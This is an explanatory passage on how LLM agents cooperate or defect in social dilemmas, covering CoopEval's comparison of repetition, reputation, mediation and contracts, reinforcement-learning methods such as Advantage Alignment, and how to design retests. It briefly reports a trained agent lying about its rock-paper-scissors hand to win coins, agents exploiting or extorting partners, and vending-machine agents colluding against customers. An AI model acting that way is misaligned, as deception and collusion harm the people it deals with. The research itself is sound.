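*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, compares remedies for agents that defect because defecting earns them more points. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, and the Traveler's Dilemma and Trust Game that Liu and colleagues also used. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. Each agent gave a probability for each action, and the software chose its move at random using those probabilities.

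In a single round with no mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games but about 20 per cent of the time in the public-goods game. The agents were told to maximise their own points, so they were following instructions when they defected. The researchers kept that goal and changed the rules in four ways.

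**Repetition.** After each round, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again, and they see the results of the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Under the formula for repeated play, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting again is at least 50 per cent, so 80 per cent is enough.

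In a **reputation** system, players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows them the records of that partner's earlier partners. In theory the added records help, because an agent that defected against another defector may deserve better treatment than one that defected against a cooperator.

**Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, a rule that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. The agents vote for every proposal they approve of, and the software picks one of those with the most votes. Each agent then delegates its move or plays for itself. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 2. A player that stays out and defects earns only 1, because the mediator defects too. A mediator that always cooperates would fail, because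 a player could earn 3 by staying out and defecting.

**Contracts.** Each agent proposes a contract that attaches a payment to each action, and the agents vote on the proposals in the same way. The winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it. The software then makes the payments for the actions the players take.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that fully rational players can sustain cooperation under all four mechanisms, although the reputation result needs the fuller record. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because the players can also all refuse to delegate or sign and keep defecting.

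### A contract with numbers

We can extend the prisoner's dilemma above with a contract that gives anyone who cooperates 2 points from the other player. Your payoff is listed first.

| What the players do | Payoffs without the contract | Payment | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | The two payments cancel | 2, 2 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0, 3 | The other pays you 2 | 2, 1 |
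| You defect, the other cooperates | 3, 0 | You pay the other 2 | 1, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | None | 1, 1 |

You now earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. The other player faces the same payoffs, so both cooperate and neither gains nor loses from the payments. A selfish player also has a reason to sign, because it expects 2 points with the contract and 1 without it.

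With a payment of x points, cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − x, and against a defector if x > 1. Any payment above 1 point therefore makes cooperating the better choice in both cases.

The same 2-point contract would fail in the Trust Game, where one player earns 20 by defecting against a cooperator and 10 by cooperating. Defecting would still earn that player 18 under the contract, and cooperating becomes the better choice only if the payment exceeds 10. This may help explain why the models wrote weaker contracts for that game. For most models, between 50 and 67 per cent of their Trust Game proposals would have made cooperation stable, and for Claude the figure was 83 per cent. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of all proposals would have done so.

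### Which mechanisms worked

The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues published.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
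| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, mostly because they did much better than the other remedies in the public-goods game. In the Trust Game, repetition did best.

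Repetition lost much of its effect when the co-players changed, even though the agents could see each new partner's record. Contrary to the theory's assumptions about how agents use these records, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future gives an agent less reason to protect its reputation. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the agents found contracts easier to understand because the terms state how the incentives have changed, while agents have to interpret a history. He also stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might work better if the agents could first agree on what counts as a good record.

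How well mediation worked depended heavily on the model. With it, Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87, while Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still randomised its choices to "stay unpredictable". Better incentives alone won't fix this failure of execution.

The average for contracts also doesn't show how the payoffs were divided. In the public-goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points per game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. The average payoff implies that about 88 per cent of choices were cooperative, so free-riding can't explain Claude's loss, most of which must have come from contract payments. The estimate of Claude's payoff has a margin of 0.62, about what we would expect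 if two of the three repeats went normally and one went very badly. Even so, the result shows that a contract can raise the group's total while leaving one signatory worse off than before.

The researchers then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. The average score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. The scores rose because models that used the mechanisms badly became rarer, not because any model learned, so the result is of little use to someone who can't choose which models take part.

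Results from a fifth game suggest that contracts are a poor remedy for some failures. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the difficulty is coordination rather than the temptation to defect. The average payoff, out of 5, was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two forms of reputation. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the social dilemmas. Contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because proposing, voting and signing gave them more chances to make mistakes.

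Designers who control the payoffs can change them to encourage cooperation. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a framework in which players contribute to a public good one after another, with rewards set so that everyone contributing is an equilibrium.

### Training for cooperation

Contracts need software that can enforce payments. Where none exists, a developer can try to change the model by reinforcement learning. The model plays many games, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to higher rewards. The outcome depends on which players' rewards training uses.

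*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three answers. One of its games, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide ten coins in each round. The players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the software divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

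If all ten coins go to the player who values them more, that player earns 100 points and the other earns 0. Each player has the better hand about half the time, so each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

| What training rewarded | Average with a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's average |
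|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| The agent's own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

These figures are for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training on the agent's own points produced greedy play in all three of the researchers' games, and also did so with Llama and Gemma models. Training on the sum of the players' points produced nearly perfect cooperation among copies of the agent, but a greedy partner could easily exploit such an agent.

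Advantage Alignment tries to teach reciprocity. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. If A_t is the advantage of the agent's move for itself and B_t the advantage for its partner, training gives the move a weight of

A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, a number below 1, gives older rounds less weight. When the agent has been doing well, the sum in brackets is positive, so training encourages moves that help the partner. When the agent has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training discourages them.

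The researchers also trained new opponents to exploit finished agents. The opponent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, learned to lie. For example, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

The method's agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo-3-7B, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed output.

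These tests used new partners but only the games from training. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also examined new games. Training on game outcomes brought the most stable gains when the model took a single seat rather than playing a whole team or against itself. But training for too long made the model's messages formulaic and its habits rigid, and its performance in the new games fell. A developer who watched only the training games could miss when further training started to do harm.

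The choice of training partners also matters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they trained against a mix of learning and fixed partners. Without that variety, they had no reason to learn to recognise different kinds of partner. But an agent that had learned to adapt to its partners could also be exploited. When the researchers froze it, a new agent learned to extort a larger share from it.

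Moral training carries a similar risk. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

### Designing the retest

The investigator should set aside the test scenarios before choosing a remedy, because repeated adjustments can fit the remedy to the games already seen. For a remedy developed on the pond game, the test scenarios could include a pasture with a different growth rate, a group of seven players and a lake that refills completely no matter how much the players take. Leaving fish in that lake has no benefit, so an agent that still takes only 10 is limiting its catch out of habit.

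The partners should also vary, and should include copies of the agent and strangers, as in the Concordia Contest. Some of the strangers should be hostile: one that always defects, one that cooperates for half the game and then defects, and one that tries to talk the agent out of its share. If the budget allows, the investigator should also train an opponent against the finished agent, as Piche and colleagues did, because a new learner may find a weakness that the scripted partners miss.

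Each scenario needs three versions of the agent: the original, one with the remedy, and one with a neutral change that adds the same amount of text or computation. The coders should use the same codebook as before, so that they can see whether one failure has replaced another. For example, a goal reminder might reduce goal loss but make broken promises more common. They should read old and new transcripts in mixed order, with any reminder text removed.

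Judging the result requires looking at how individual agents behave, as well as at the total catch or average payoff. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues for counting how many agents are conditional cooperators, free-riders and punishers, and comparing the mix with that of human groups. The human mix is a sensible target for a simulation of society, but a company may want fewer free-riders than human groups have. The count is still useful in that case because it separates conditional cooperators from agents that give to everybody.

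The following invented results show the percentage of cooperative choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agent is told to maximise its own total.

| Test | Before | With remedy A | With remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original games, with copies | 40 | 85 | 95 |
| New games, with copies | 38 | 76 | 93 |
| New games, with strangers that reciprocate | 45 | 78 | 94 |
| New games, with a partner that always defects | 10 | 13 | 90 |

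Remedy B has taught the agent to cooperate whether or not its partner reciprocates, although it looks better than remedy A until the last row. Before treatment, the agent's cooperation rate was 35 percentage points higher with reciprocating strangers than with the constant defector. That gap grows to 65 points with remedy A and shrinks to 4 with remedy B. With the customary payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a constant defector 90 per cent of the time earns 0.1 points per round, compared with 0.9 before treatment.

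The investigator should also remove the remedy in some games. Agents that cooperated because of a contract will probably defect again without it, which is acceptable only if the contract will be in force when the agents are deployed. An agent changed by training should keep cooperating without any extra text in its prompt.

Finally, agents should refuse some agreements. An enforceable contract would have helped the vending-machine agents keep their agreements not to undercut each other, at their customers' expense. At least one test game should therefore offer the players a profitable deal that harms someone outside the group, to show whether the agent accepts it more often with the remedy than without it.
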